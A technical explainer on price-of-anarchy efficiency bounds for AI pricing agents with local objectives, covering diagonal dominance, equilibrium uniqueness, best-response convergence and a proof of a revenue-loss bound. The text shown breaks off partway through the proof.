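# Price of anarchy bounds for AI agents with local objectives: what diagonal dominance guarantees

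## Agents with local objectives and the price of anarchy

The price of anarchy, a measure from game theory, compares what a group of decision-makers achieves when each pursues its own objective with what a single planner could achieve by choosing for all of them. Researchers have used it to study road traffic, data networks, supply chains and auctions. It is now also useful for studying AI agents that set prices, claim computing capacity or bid for advertising slots, because each usually works towards its own target in an environment that other such agents keep changing. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026), for example, applies the measure to this setting.

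It seems natural that little should go wrong when agents barely affect one another. Diagonal dominance makes that intuition precise by requiring, roughly, that each agent's effect on its own outcome outweigh the combined cross-effects between it and the others. In one well-studied class of pricing games, this condition guarantees a single equilibrium and sets a lower bound on efficiency. How useful the guarantee is for real agents depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook, and explaining them requires a few definitions.

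### Local and joint objectives

In a game, each player chooses an action, such as a price, and receives a payoff, a number that can depend on everyone's actions. Here the players are the agents. The vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ) lists the actions of all n agents, and uᵢ(x) is the payoff of agent i. The payoff that an agent maximises is its local objective, "local" because it leaves out the agent's effects on the other agents' payoffs. Economists call these omitted effects externalities.

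The joint objective, W(x), is the measure used to judge the group's result. It is usually the sum of the payoffs, W(x) = u₁(x) + … + uₙ(x), and the actions that maximise it are the joint optimum. *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2007) also discusses an egalitarian objective, which depends only on the worst-off player's outcome. The same game can be efficient under one of these objectives and inefficient under the other.

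Agents often have local objectives because nobody has the power to give them a shared one. Sellers on an online marketplace, for example, own their products separately, see only their own sales data and cannot control each other's prices. *Decentralized Multi-product Pricing* (Chen, Jiang and Jasin, 2026) explains why local objectives also arise inside a single firm. To price 100 products jointly, a firm has to estimate 10,000 numbers, one for the effect of each price on each product's demand, and coordinate price experiments across the whole range. It is much simpler to give every product a learning module that tracks that product's revenue and adjusts its price.

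Engineers can also choose local objectives deliberately. In *Distributed control and game design*, Paccagnan (2018) considers cooperative machines whose designer can choose each machine's objective, and asks which objectives make every resulting equilibrium recover a large fraction of the best achievable total. The price of anarchy then measures how well the chosen objectives do this.

### Equilibrium and the efficiency ratio

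An agent's best response is the action that maximises its local objective while the others' actions stay fixed. If every agent is playing a best response to the rest, the actions form a Nash equilibrium: no agent can gain by changing only its own action. In symbols, x is a Nash equilibrium if

uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ)

for every agent i and every alternative action yᵢ, where x₋ᵢ stands for the actions of everyone except i. The definition rules out profitable moves by one agent at a time. It leaves open whether all of them could do better by moving together, and that gap is what the price of anarchy measures.

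*Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1999) introduced the ratio now called the price of anarchy to measure how much performance is lost when internet users and service providers act without a central authority. Computer scientists already had ways to measure the loss from missing information and from limited computing power, and the new ratio measured the loss from missing coordination. In the simplest case, two agents each send one unit of traffic over either of two identical links. If each tosses a coin to pick a link, neither can do better by changing its odds, so this is an equilibrium. Both end up on the same link half the time, so the expected load on the busier link is 1.5. A planner would assign one agent to each link, for a load of 1. The ratio is therefore 3/2, and the paper proves that it is never higher on two identical links, however many agents share them.

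The 1999 paper called the price of anarchy the "coordination ratio". According to Roughgarden and Tardos, Papadimitriou introduced the term "price of anarchy" in 2001, and Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) adopted it in the journal version of their paper.

The literature does not agree on which way up to write the ratio. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou divided the cost at equilibrium by the lowest possible cost, so their figure is at least 1 and a larger one is worse. With payoffs in place of costs, the same division gives at most 1, and larger is better. Some authors put the optimum on top for payoffs as well. To keep everything on one scale, the efficiency ratio here is always at most 1:

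efficiency ratio = W(x) ÷ W(joint optimum).

For costs, the fraction is inverted, so the 3/2 above becomes 2/3. The price of anarchy is the lowest efficiency ratio over all equilibria of a game, or of a class of games. Despite the name, a high price of anarchy therefore means that even the worst equilibrium is efficient.

The word "lowest" matters when a game has several equilibria. Roughgarden and Tardos give an example that, with ten agents, works like this. Each agent must use one of two links. One link costs 10 in total and the other slightly more than 1, and the users of a link split its cost equally. Suppose all ten are on the expensive link, paying 1 each. An agent that moves alone to the cheap link has to cover its full cost, slightly more than 1, so nobody moves. The group pays 10 where about 1 would do, an efficiency ratio of roughly 0.1. All ten on the cheap link is an equilibrium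 too, with a ratio of 1. The price of anarchy of this game is the 0.1, because nothing in the definition of equilibrium says which of the two the agents will land on. (The ratio for the best equilibrium has its own name, the price of stability.)

No lower bound on efficiency holds for all games. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Roughgarden and Tardos use, each of two players bears a cost of 4 at the only equilibrium but would bear 2 if both cooperated, so the efficiency ratio is 1/2. The ratio falls towards 0 as the equilibrium costs grow without limit. A useful guarantee therefore has to specify a class of games and the property that rules out cases like this one.

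### Two pricing agents

Take two agents that each set the price of one product, with no production costs. Agent 1 charges p₁ and agent 2 charges p₂. The quantities they sell are

D₁ = 10 − p₁ + 0.5p₂

D₂ = 10 − p₂ + 0.5p₁.

The products are substitutes. When agent 2 raises its price by 1, it loses one unit of sales, and agent 1 gains half a unit.

Agent 1's local objective is its revenue, p₁D₁ = 10p₁ − p₁² + 0.5p₁p₂. For any fixed p₂ this is a parabola with a single peak, at the price where its slope is zero:

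10 − 2p₁ + 0.5p₂ = 0, which gives the best response p₁ = 5 + 0.25p₂.

By symmetry, agent 2's best response is p₂ = 5 + 0.25p₁. The two equations have only one solution, p₁ = p₂ = 20/3, or about 6.67, which is the Nash equilibrium. Each agent sells 6.67 units and earns 44.4, for a total of 88.9.

A planner who wants the largest total revenue maximises the sum of the two objectives, 10p₁ + 10p₂ − p₁² − p₂² + p₁p₂. Setting the slope in p₁ to zero gives 10 − 2p₁ + p₂ = 0, and doing the same for p₂ gives this equation with the prices swapped. Solving the two equations gives a price of 10 for both products.

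| | Nash equilibrium | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Price of each product | 6.67 | 10 |
| Units sold by each agent | 6.67 | 5 |
| Revenue of each agent | 44.4 | 50 |
| Total revenue | 88.9 | 100 |

The efficiency ratio is 88.9 ÷ 100, or 0.889 (exactly 8/9). Because the game has only one equilibrium, this is also its price of anarchy. Chen and colleagues prove a general lower bound on this ratio for pricing games of this kind, and the ratio in this example equals that bound.

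Where do the missing 11.1 units of revenue go? Compare the two slopes. The planner's slope in p₁ is

(10 − 2p₁ + 0.5p₂) + 0.5p₂.

The part in brackets is the effect of agent 1's price on its own revenue, and agent 1 sets it to zero. The last term, 0.5p₂, is the effect on agent 2's revenue, because each unit increase in agent 1's price gives agent 2 half a unit of extra sales at price p₂. This externality is not part of agent 1's local objective, and at the equilibrium it equals 3.33. A very small price rise by agent 1 would cost it almost nothing and earn agent 2 about 3.33 times the rise. Agent 2 also ignores the effect of its price on agent 1, so both prices stay below the level that maximises total revenue.

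Both agents would earn more if they both charged 10, but they will not stay at that price if each best-responds to the other. If agent 2 charges 10, agent 1 does best at 7.5, where it earns 56.25 instead of 50. Agent 2's revenue then drops from 50 to 37.5, a loss twice as large as agent 1's gain.

### The interaction matrix

The slopes in the two demand equations fit into a small table, the interaction matrix:

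| | Price of agent 1 | Price of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand of agent 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Demand of agent 2 | 0.5 | −1 |

The diagonal entries are own-effects, which measure how much an agent's demand changes with its own price. The off-diagonal entries are cross-effects, which measure how much an agent's demand changes with another agent's price. Row 1 lists the effects on agent 1's demand, and column 1 lists the effects of agent 1's price. The table reads the same way with more agents or with actions other than prices.

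The matrix here is symmetric, which hides the different roles of rows and columns. Suppose the lower-left entry were 0.3 instead of 0.5, so that agent 1's price had less influence on agent 2's demand. Agent 1's best response would still be 5 + 0.25p₂, because it depends only on row 1, but the term agent 1 leaves out would shrink to 0.3p₂, because that term comes from column 1. Since an agent responds to the effects in its row and ignores those in its column, there is reason for a condition meant to limit the loss from ignored effects to involve both.

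A cross-effect is positive for substitutes, as in the example, and negative for complements, such as a device and its accessory, because a higher price for one complement reduces sales of the other. With complements, the term the agent ignores is also negative, so the planner prefers a lower price than the agent would pick for itself. Chen and colleagues allow both signs in the same matrix, and their guarantee depends on the absolute sizes of the cross-effects. In the example, the cross-effect is half the size of the own-effect.

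### The case for leaving the agents alone

In the two-agent game, perfect coordination would raise total revenue from 88.9 to 100, or 12.5%. If building and running a coordinator costs more than that gain, the firm should not build one. Roughgarden and Tardos make the general point that controlling the players brings only a small benefit when all equilibria are close to the optimum. The argument has four premises when applied to AI agents.

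1. **The agents' payoffs are smooth and concave.** Smooth means that a payoff has no jumps or kinks as actions change. Concave means that, as an agent varies its own action, the payoff curves downwards like the revenue parabola above, so that a slope of zero marks a best response. For nonlinear demand, Chen and colleagues need more than this: each product's demand has to be concave in all the prices at once.

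2. **Their cross-effects are small relative to their own-effects.** Diagonal dominance is the exact form of this premise. It is a claim about numbers in the interaction matrix, which for deployed agents somebody would have to measure.

3. **The agents settle at the equilibrium.** A bound on equilibria is meaningful only if the players reach one, as Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, stresses. They may fail to coordinate on one of several equilibria, or finding one may be computationally intractable. Agents built on language models may also settle somewhere else. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), such agents shared network resources and played Cournot games, in which firms choose quantities instead of prices. Given objectives that spanned many rounds and a framing in which one side's gain was not the other's loss, they tended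 towards cooperative outcomes, largely through reasoning about fairness.

4. **The joint objective is the one that matters.** In the example, the joint objective is the sellers' total revenue. Their customers pay 6.67 at the equilibrium and 10 at the joint optimum, and would hardly call the difference a loss.

Conclusion: little is lost by leaving the agents uncoordinated.

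## Diagonal dominance and the uniqueness of equilibrium

Cross-effects can be small relative to own-effects in several senses. The other agents may have little effect on each agent, each agent may have little effect on the others, or the effects may be large but partly cancel. Each sense leads to a different mathematical condition, and some of these conditions have confusingly similar names. Most concern whether a game has a single equilibrium, not whether that equilibrium is good.

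### Dominance by rows and by columns

Write bᵢⱼ for the entry in row i and column j of the interaction matrix, the effect of agent j's price on agent i's demand. Adding up the absolute cross-effects in an agent's row and dividing by the size of its own-effect gives

row ratio of agent i = (sum of |bᵢⱼ| over all j ≠ i) ÷ |bᵢᵢ|.

The column ratio does the same with the agent's column:

column ratio of agent i = (sum of |bⱼᵢ| over all j ≠ i) ÷ |bᵢᵢ|.

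A matrix is row dominant if every row ratio is below 1, and column dominant if every column ratio is below 1. "Diagonal dominance" alone usually means row dominance. Chen and colleagues assume two-sided dominance, which means both row and column dominance. Their coupling parameter μ is the largest row or column ratio, so two-sided dominance is equivalent to μ < 1.

All four ratios are 0.5 in the two-agent pricing example. It takes three agents to show the difference between rows and columns clearly. Suppose agent 1 sells a well-known brand, and its price matters a good deal to two smaller sellers:

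| | Price of agent 1 | Price of agent 2 | Price of agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand of agent 1 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Demand of agent 2 | 0.8 | −1 | 0.1 |
| Demand of agent 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −1 |

The row ratios are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, so the matrix is row dominant, which means each seller's demand depends more on its own price than on the other two prices together. But the matrix is not column dominant. Agent 1, the big brand, has a column ratio of 1.6, because raising its price by 1 changes the other two sellers' demand by 1.6 units in total and its own by only 1. Therefore μ is 1.6.

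### Why a dominant matrix is invertible

A square matrix M is invertible if Mx = c has exactly one solution x for every c. It is enough to check that Mx = 0 only when x = 0, since the difference between two solutions of Mx = c is a solution of Mx = 0.

Suppose that M is row dominant and that Mx = 0 for some x that is not all zeros. Let xᵢ be the entry of x with the largest absolute value. In row i of the equations, the term mᵢᵢxᵢ has to cancel all the others, so

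|mᵢᵢ| |xᵢ| ≤ sum of |mᵢⱼ| |xⱼ| ≤ |xᵢ| × (sum of |mᵢⱼ|) < |xᵢ| |mᵢᵢ|,

with both sums over j ≠ i. The second step holds because no entry of x is larger than xᵢ, and the last step is row dominance. The chain puts a number below itself, which is impossible, so M is invertible. A column-dominant matrix is invertible too, because swapping its rows and columns makes it row dominant and does not affect invertibility.

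### One equilibrium in the linear pricing game

With n agents and linear demand, agent i sells

Dᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢᵢpᵢ + (sum of bᵢⱼpⱼ over j ≠ i),

where aᵢ is its demand when all prices are zero and bᵢᵢ is negative. As in the two-agent example, its best response is the price at which the slope of its revenue pᵢDᵢ is zero:

aᵢ + 2bᵢᵢpᵢ + (sum of bᵢⱼpⱼ over j ≠ i) = 0.

A set of prices is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it satisfies this equation for every agent. The own-effect appears twice because an agent's price affects its revenue in two ways, as the price of each unit and through the number of units sold. The other agents' prices affect its revenue only through the number of units sold.

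The equilibrium equations contain the interaction matrix with its diagonal doubled, called the marginal-payoff matrix. Its entries give how the slope of each agent's payoff changes with every agent's action. In the two-agent example, its rows are (−2, 0.5) and (0.5, −2). Doubling the diagonal halves every row ratio, so the marginal-payoff matrix is row dominant whenever the row ratios of the interaction matrix are all below 2. It is then invertible, so the game has exactly one equilibrium.

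This argument does not depend on the signs of the cross-effects or on the columns. The three-seller game above therefore has a unique equilibrium, even though its μ of 1.6 puts it outside the class that Chen and colleagues study. They need μ < 1 for a different reason, which involves the planner.

### Best responses that close in on the equilibrium

Row ratios below 2 also guarantee that agents can find the equilibrium by a simple procedure. In each round, every agent sets its best response to the prices of the round before. If all the old prices are within a distance e of their equilibrium values, the new price of agent i is within

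(sum of |bᵢⱼ| over j ≠ i) × e ÷ (2|bᵢᵢ|),

which is half its row ratio times e. Each round therefore multiplies the largest gap by a factor of at most half the largest row ratio. Mathematicians call a map with this property a contraction.

In the two-agent example, the row ratio is 0.5 and the factor is 0.25. If both agents start at a price of 0, they move to 5, then 6.25, then 6.56, approaching the equilibrium of 6.67. Their distance from it falls from 6.67 to 1.67, 0.42 and 0.10. The same calculation gives a second proof of uniqueness. If there were two different equilibria, each update would have to bring them closer together, but an update leaves every equilibrium unchanged, so there can be only one.

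The contraction argument still holds when prices are limited. If an agent may only charge between 0 and 100, its best response is the price it would choose without the limits, moved to the nearest permitted price if it falls outside the range. This adjustment cannot increase the distance between two prices, so the best-response map is still a contraction.

Hefti (2014), in *The relationship between stability and uniqueness in models*, describes how early work on such adjustment relied on row and column sums of the best-response slopes. When every agent chooses a single number, the row-sum test is equivalent to diagonal dominance of the marginal-payoff matrix. This test is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. The exact test uses eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix scales the vectors it maps to multiples of themselves. In a linear game, simultaneous best responses converge from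 every starting point if and only if every eigenvalue of the best-response slope matrix has absolute value below 1.

Daniel Gabay and Hervé Moulin's condition of 1980 extends row dominance to payoffs that need not be quadratic. It requires the marginal-payoff matrix to be row dominant at every action profile:

|∂²uᵢ/∂xᵢ²| > sum of |∂²uᵢ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ| over j ≠ i.

In the linear pricing game this means row ratios below 2, not below 1, which is easy to miss when a source says only that "diagonal dominance holds". *On the Tikhonov well-posedness of concave games and Cournot oligopoly games* proves that Gabay and Moulin's hypotheses also imply that the agents' actions approach the equilibrium as their possible gains from changing those actions shrink towards zero. This helps justify using software that stops searching when it is close enough. In the two-agent example, if each agent's price is within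 0.1 of its best response, the largest distance e between a price and its equilibrium value satisfies e ≤ 0.1 + 0.25e, so neither price is more than 0.14 from equilibrium.

Row dominance also depends on the units in which we measure the agents' actions. Take a marginal-payoff matrix with rows (−2, 3) and (0.5, −2). The first row fails because 2 is less than 3. But if we measure agent 1's action in units twice as large, the first column doubles, the rows become (−4, 3) and (1, −2), and both pass. Kolstad and Mathiesen (1986), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Uniqueness of a Cournot Equilibrium*, allow for such changes of units by including weights in their definition of dominance, and the weighted version is enough for a unique equilibrium in the markets they study.

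### Rosen's condition and strong monotonicity

The best-known uniqueness condition for games with concave payoffs is diagonal strict concavity, which differs from diagonal dominance despite the similar name. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, defined this condition on all players' payoffs jointly and proved that a concave game satisfying it has exactly one equilibrium. He also proved that a gradual adjustment process in continuous time converges to that equilibrium from any starting point.

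Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016), in *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium*, restate Rosen's condition, diagonal strict concavity, as follows. Let gᵢ(x) be agent i's marginal payoff, the slope of its payoff in its own action. There must be positive weights rᵢ such that, for any two different action profiles x and y,

sum of rᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)(gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(y)) < 0.

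Roughly, agents whose actions are higher in x than in y have, on the whole, less to gain at x from raising them further. When the equilibria are not at the limits of the permitted actions, all marginal payoffs are zero at each equilibrium. If there were two different equilibria x and y, the sum would therefore be zero, which the condition forbids, so the equilibrium is unique. The weights are allowed because multiplying an agent's payoff by a positive number does not change its best responses.

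A strongly monotone game meets a stricter version of this condition, in which all the weights are 1 and the sum is at most −α times the squared distance between x and y, for some fixed α > 0. Parise and Ozdaglar (2017), in *A variational inequality framework for network games*, use the stricter version because it also guarantees that an equilibrium exists when actions have no upper limit. Rosen's existence proof needs a bounded set of actions.

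Two-sided dominance of the marginal-payoff matrix implies strong monotonicity. With equal weights, the sum above depends on each pair of agents only through the average of their two cross-effects. If the absolute values of the cross-effects in agent i's row add up to less than that of its diagonal entry, and the same holds for its column, then it also holds for the averages. The averaged matrix is therefore symmetric and diagonally dominant with a negative diagonal, which makes the sum negative. For the linear pricing game, μ < 2 is enough.

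Row dominance alone does not guarantee strong monotonicity, as an example by Parise and Ozdaglar shows. Agent 1, the leader, has a best response that does not depend on the other agents, and each of five followers lowers its action by 0.9 for every unit that the leader adds. The row ratios of the marginal-payoff matrix are 0 for the leader and 0.9 for the followers, so the matrix is row dominant. Best responses settle after two rounds, as the leader moves to its preferred action and the followers then adjust. But between a profile where the leader plays 9 and the followers 0 and one where the leader plays 0 and the followers 4, the leader contributes −81 to the equal-weight sum and each follower contributes +16.4. The total is +1, and strong monotonicity requires a negative total, so the game is not strongly monotone.

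If the leader has a weight of 2, the total becomes −80, and the sum is also negative for every other pair of profiles. More generally, for quadratic payoffs, row dominance of the marginal-payoff matrix implies Rosen's condition for some choice of weights. However, neither Rosen's condition nor strong monotonicity implies row dominance.

Rosen's condition can be hard to confirm even when the equilibrium is unique. The usual check is to add the matrix of slopes of the weighted marginal payoffs to its transpose (the matrix with rows and columns swapped) and see whether the result is negative definite, meaning that it gives a negative value in every direction. Altman and colleagues apply this check to two agents who bid for a divisible resource, each receiving a share equal to its bid divided by the sum of the bids. If each agent values the whole resource at 1 and pays its bid, the only equilibrium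 is for both to bid 1/4. Yet the check fails for every choice of weights when one of the bids is zero. They leave open whether Rosen's condition itself holds, and handle the game with a generalised version of it.

### Three measures of a network

Parise and Ozdaglar also consider games in which each agent responds to a weighted sum of the others' actions. A matrix G holds the weights, with Gᵢⱼ measuring the influence of agent j on agent i. The weights are never negative, and the diagonal is zero. Let κ₁ be the weakest effect that any agent's action has on its own marginal payoff, and κ₂ the strongest effect of the weighted sum, both as absolute values. Their conditions all take the form

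κ₁ > κ₂ × (size of G),

and differ in how they measure the size of the network.

The infinity norm is the largest row sum of G, so with this norm the condition is a cautious form of row dominance. It compares the weakest own-effect with the strongest cross-effects anywhere in the network. The condition guarantees that the equilibrium is unique and that best responses converge, but it does not guarantee strong monotonicity, as the example of the leader and its followers shows.

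A condition on the spectral norm of G, the largest factor by which G can lengthen a vector, guarantees all three properties. On a symmetric network the spectral norm is never larger than the infinity norm, so the spectral condition is easier to meet. On an asymmetric network either norm can be larger. If one leader influences everyone else with weight 1, the infinity norm stays at 1 while the spectral norm grows like the square root of the number of followers. If the arrows are reversed, so that one agent listens to five others who listen to nobody, the infinity norm is 5 and the spectral norm is only 2.24. In another example, where one trendsetter influences the group much more than any other member does, the spectral condition guarantees uniqueness for interaction strengths up to 0.57, and the infinity-norm condition guarantees it up to 0.83.

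The third measure is the absolute value of the smallest eigenvalue of G. This measure applies only to symmetric networks. It never exceeds the other two and can be far smaller. When all N agents influence each other with weight 1, both norms equal N − 1, but the smallest eigenvalue is −1 for any N.

The minimum-eigenvalue condition does not guarantee a unique equilibrium by itself, because the direction of the responses also matters. For example, if each of three or more agents wants to match the average action of the others, the condition holds, but every profile in which they all take the same action is an equilibrium. The condition works for strategic substitutes, where each agent does less when the others do more. (Sellers of substitute products are usually the opposite case, since each raises its price when the others do.) If strategic substitutes also respond to their neighbours with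 equal strength, the game is strongly monotone. If the strengths are unequal, strong monotonicity can fail, but Parise and Ozdaglar prove that the equilibrium is still unique when each action is a single number.

For quadratic payoffs and one-dimensional actions, the implications are:

| Condition | Unique equilibrium | Simultaneous best responses converge | Strongly monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row dominance of the marginal-payoff matrix | Yes | Yes | Not always |
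| Two-sided dominance of the same matrix | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Infinity-norm condition | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Spectral-norm condition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum-eigenvalue condition, strategic substitutes of equal strength | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Minimum-eigenvalue condition, strategic substitutes of unequal strength | Yes | Not always | Not always |
| Minimum-eigenvalue condition, other cases | Not always | Not always | Not always |
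| Strong monotonicity | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Rosen's diagonal strict concavity | Yes, if one exists | Not always | Not always |

### A common pool: one equilibrium, but no convergence

The gap between a unique equilibrium and convergent best responses shows up in one of the simplest models of a shared resource. N agents draw amounts x₁, …, x_N from a common pool, and agent i receives

uᵢ = xᵢ(b − total use),

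where b is a positive number. Each unit is worth less the more everyone takes. The own-effect on the value of a unit is −1 and so is every cross-effect, which makes every row ratio N − 1. Dominance of the interaction matrix already fails with two agents. The weaker requirement for uniqueness, a row ratio below 2, holds for two agents and fails for three or more.

The equilibrium is unique all the same. Setting the slope of agent i's payoff to zero gives

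b − total use − xᵢ = 0, or xᵢ = b − total use.

The right-hand side is the same for everyone, so all agents take the same amount, x = b − Nx, and the only solution is x = b/(N + 1). (Together they take more than the b/2 that a planner would choose.) Requiring the amounts to be non-negative adds no equilibria. An agent would take nothing only if total use had reached b, but then nobody else would want to take anything, so total use could not be b.

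The diagonal dominance test doesn't show this because it uses only the absolute values of the matrix entries. In the pool, an agent's marginal payoff falls when either it or any other agent uses more. If everyone takes a little more, all these effects reduce the incentive to do so. The marginal-payoff matrix has −2 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else, so its eigenvalues are −1 and −(N + 1). Both are negative for any number of agents, so the game is strongly monotone.

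Kolstad and Mathiesen's main theorem does take account of signs. It covers Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities, and the pool is a simple case if b − total use is the market price. The theorem assumes that output is bounded and that each firm's profit has a suitable single-peaked shape. Apart from knife-edge cases, the equilibrium is then unique if and only if the determinant of the marginal-payoff matrix, with its signs reversed and only the firms that produce anything included, is positive at every equilibrium. For the pool, this determinant is N + 1. Kolstad and Mathiesen interpret the condition as requiring own-effects to outweigh cross-effects "on average", whereas dominance requires this for each firm separately and ignores any cancellation.

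Agents that best-respond simultaneously may not converge. Agent i's best response is half of what the others leave, (b − use by the others)/2. If all agents start with the same deviation from equilibrium, each round multiplies that deviation by −(N − 1)/2. With two agents the factor is −1/2, so they converge, alternating between using too much and too little. With three it is −1, so they oscillate indefinitely. With four it is −1.5, so the swings grow until they reach the limits on the agents' actions.

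Parise and Ozdaglar include a four-agent game with the same best responses as the pool with b = 2. In equilibrium, each agent takes 0.4. If all agents start at 0, each responds by taking 1. Total use is then 4, twice the level at which a unit becomes worthless, and each agent's payoff is −2. Each agent then responds by taking nothing, and the cycle repeats.

The cycle arises because all four agents react at the same moment to the current state of the pool, which each of them reads correctly. Hefti finds that such adjustment is so fragile in symmetric games because agents move simultaneously, and that taking turns, or having different expectations about what the others will do, tends to stabilise it. In the pool, taking turns leads to the equilibrium from any starting point, because all the agents' marginal payoffs are slopes of one common function, and each move to a best response increases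 that function. The agents can also reach the equilibrium while moving simultaneously if they move only halfway to their best responses each round. Starting from 0, they go to 0.5, 0.375 and 0.406, and soon settle at 0.4.

Taking turns does not guarantee convergence in every strongly monotone game. Parise and Ozdaglar change one agent in their example so that it takes 1.5 units more for each unit the others add. The game remains strongly monotone, but there is no longer a single function that increases whenever any agent improves its own outcome, and best responses oscillate whether the agents move together or one after another. Convergence therefore requires more than uniqueness. Hefti proves that in a broad class of smooth games, there is only one equilibrium if every equilibrium is stable under one of the standard adjustment processes, but a unique equilibrium need not be stable.

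### A strong cross-effect: one equilibrium, but a poor one

In the two-agent pricing example, raise the cross-effect from 0.5 to 1.5:

D₁ = 10 − p₁ + 1.5p₂

D₂ = 10 − p₂ + 1.5p₁.

The row and column ratios are now 1.5, which is below 2, so the equilibrium is still unique. Each agent's best response is 5 plus 0.75 times the other's price, so both charge 20 at equilibrium. Each sells 20 units and earns 400, for a total of 800. Simultaneous best responses still converge, with the gap shrinking by a quarter each round. The game is also strongly monotone and passes every test of uniqueness and stability described so far.

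If both agents charge the same price p, each sells 10 + 0.5p units, because an agent loses fewer sales by raising its own price than it gains from the other's increase. Total revenue is 20p + p², which grows without limit, so the planner has no optimum to compare with the equilibrium revenue of 800. If both prices are capped at 100, the planner would charge 100 for each product and earn 12,000. The equilibrium price stays at 20, so the efficiency ratio is 800 ÷ 12,000, or about 0.07. A cap of 200 lowers the ratio to about 0.02.

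The difference comes from the doubled diagonal. An agent counts its own-effect twice and the cross-effects on its demand once, so its own-effect can outweigh cross-effects of up to twice its size. The planner counts the cross-effects in both directions. Its condition for agent 1's price is

10 − 2p₁ + 3p₂ = 0,

with a 3 where the agent's own condition has 1.5. The own-effect has lost its advantage, and the threshold falls from 2 to 1. Chen and colleagues show that μ < 1 always gives the planner a single, finite optimum, and that for any μ of 1 or more some games have none.

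No real market behaves like this at all prices, since customers eventually run out of money. But a linear model fitted to a narrow range of prices could easily produce ratios between 1 and 2. Agents in such a market might converge quickly to the same prices from every starting point, but this would not show that coordination has little to add, because a game can have a unique and stable equilibrium that loses almost all of the revenue a planner could earn.

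## The efficiency guarantee and its proof

A tighter limit on the cross-effects rules out losses on that scale. Chen and colleagues prove that in a linear pricing game with μ below 1, the agents' total revenue at equilibrium is at least

4(1 − μ) ÷ (2 − μ)²

times the revenue at the joint optimum. With μ = 0.5 this comes to 2 ÷ 2.25, or 8/9, which is the efficiency ratio of the first two-agent example. The formula contains nothing but μ, so two markets with the same μ get the same guarantee, even if one has two agents and the other two thousand.

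### The assumptions

The theorem applies to the n-agent pricing game with linear demand, under these conditions:

- Each agent sets the price of one product and maximises its expected revenue. The planner maximises the sum of these revenues.
- Expected demand is linear in all the prices. Actual demand may fluctuate around it, as long as the fluctuations average zero and do not depend on the prices.
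- Every own-effect bᵢᵢ is negative.
- No row ratio or column ratio exceeds μ, and μ is below 1.
- Prices can be any real numbers, for the agents and for the planner. There are no caps, and even negative prices are allowed.
- The intercepts aᵢ (demand at zero prices) can be any real numbers, as long as they are not all zero.

Symmetry is not on the list: agent 1 may affect agent 2 strongly and feel little in return.

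Allowing unlimited prices is mostly a convenience. It lets the planner choose whatever prices the algebra gives, which yields an exact formula for the lost revenue. In their extension to nonlinear demand, Chen and colleagues prove the same lower bound for prices between zero and a cap, provided demand is never negative in that range.

Because the intercepts are free, the theorem also covers agents with production costs. Suppose that each unit costs agent i a fixed amount cᵢ and that the agent maximises profit. Let mᵢ = pᵢ − cᵢ be its markup. Its profit is mᵢDᵢ, and demand is linear in the markups, with the same slopes as before but different intercepts. The profit game is therefore the revenue game with markups in place of prices, and μ is the same. If both agents in the first example pay 2 per unit, the intercept falls from 10 to 9. Each agent's markup is 6 at equilibrium and 9 at the joint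 optimum, total profits are 72 and 81, and the ratio is again 8/9. The same substitution explains why the bounds on profit under price competition that Farahat and Perakis (2009) derived in *Profit loss in differentiated oligopolies* do not depend on marginal costs.

The theorem does not cover limits on stock or capacity, or agents that each control several products under asymmetric demand. Chen and colleagues leave both cases for future work.

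### The proof

The published proof uses matrices, but most of it can be written with ordinary sums. It compares the planner's revenue with the agents' revenue by starting at the equilibrium and deriving how much the planner could gain by moving away from it.

Write dᵢ for the size of agent i's own-effect, so that dᵢ = |bᵢᵢ| = −bᵢᵢ, and let p₁, …, pₙ be the equilibrium prices. Each agent's equilibrium condition is

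aᵢ − 2dᵢpᵢ + (sum of bᵢⱼpⱼ over j ≠ i) = 0.

Demand is the same expression with dᵢpᵢ subtracted once instead of twice. At equilibrium agent i therefore sells exactly dᵢpᵢ units and earns dᵢpᵢ², and total revenue is

W(p) = d₁p₁² + … + dₙpₙ².

In the first example, both own-effects have size 1 and both prices are 6.67, which gives 44.4 + 44.4 = 88.9. The final bound doesn't depend on the intercepts because they have dropped out of the formula.

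Now let the planner change each price by an amount tᵢ. Multiplying out the new revenue gives

W(p + t) − W(p) = (sum of eᵢtᵢ) − Q(t).

The first part contains the externalities,

eᵢ = sum of bⱼᵢpⱼ over j ≠ i.

This is the effect of a small rise in agent i's price on everybody else's revenue, and all its coefficients come from column i. The effect on agent i's own revenue does not appear, because at equilibrium that slope is zero. The second part is quadratic,

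Q(t) = (sum of dᵢtᵢ²) − (sum of bᵢⱼtᵢtⱼ over all i and j with i ≠ j),

and measures how quickly the gains run out as prices move further from the equilibrium.

In the first example, both externalities are 3.33. If the planner raises both prices by t, revenue rises by 6.67t − t². This gain is largest at t = 3.33, which raises the prices from 6.67 to 10 and adds the missing 11.1 of revenue.

For any number of agents, completing the square gives the planner's largest possible gain:

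W(joint optimum) − W(p) = ¼ eᵀH⁻¹e.

Here e is the list of externalities and H is the symmetric matrix that defines Q, with dᵢ on the diagonal and −(bᵢⱼ + bⱼᵢ)/2 elsewhere. The equation gives the exact loss, which is zero only if every externality is zero.

We still need to bound this gain using μ. The gain could be large if Q has weak curvature, which would let the planner move far before the gains run out, or if the externalities are large.

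For the curvature, use the fact that |tᵢtⱼ| is never more than (tᵢ² + tⱼ²)/2. Each cross term in Q then splits into halves, one for agent i and one for agent j. Collecting the halves that belong to agent i gives tᵢ² times the average of its absolute row sum and its absolute column sum. Neither sum exceeds μdᵢ, so

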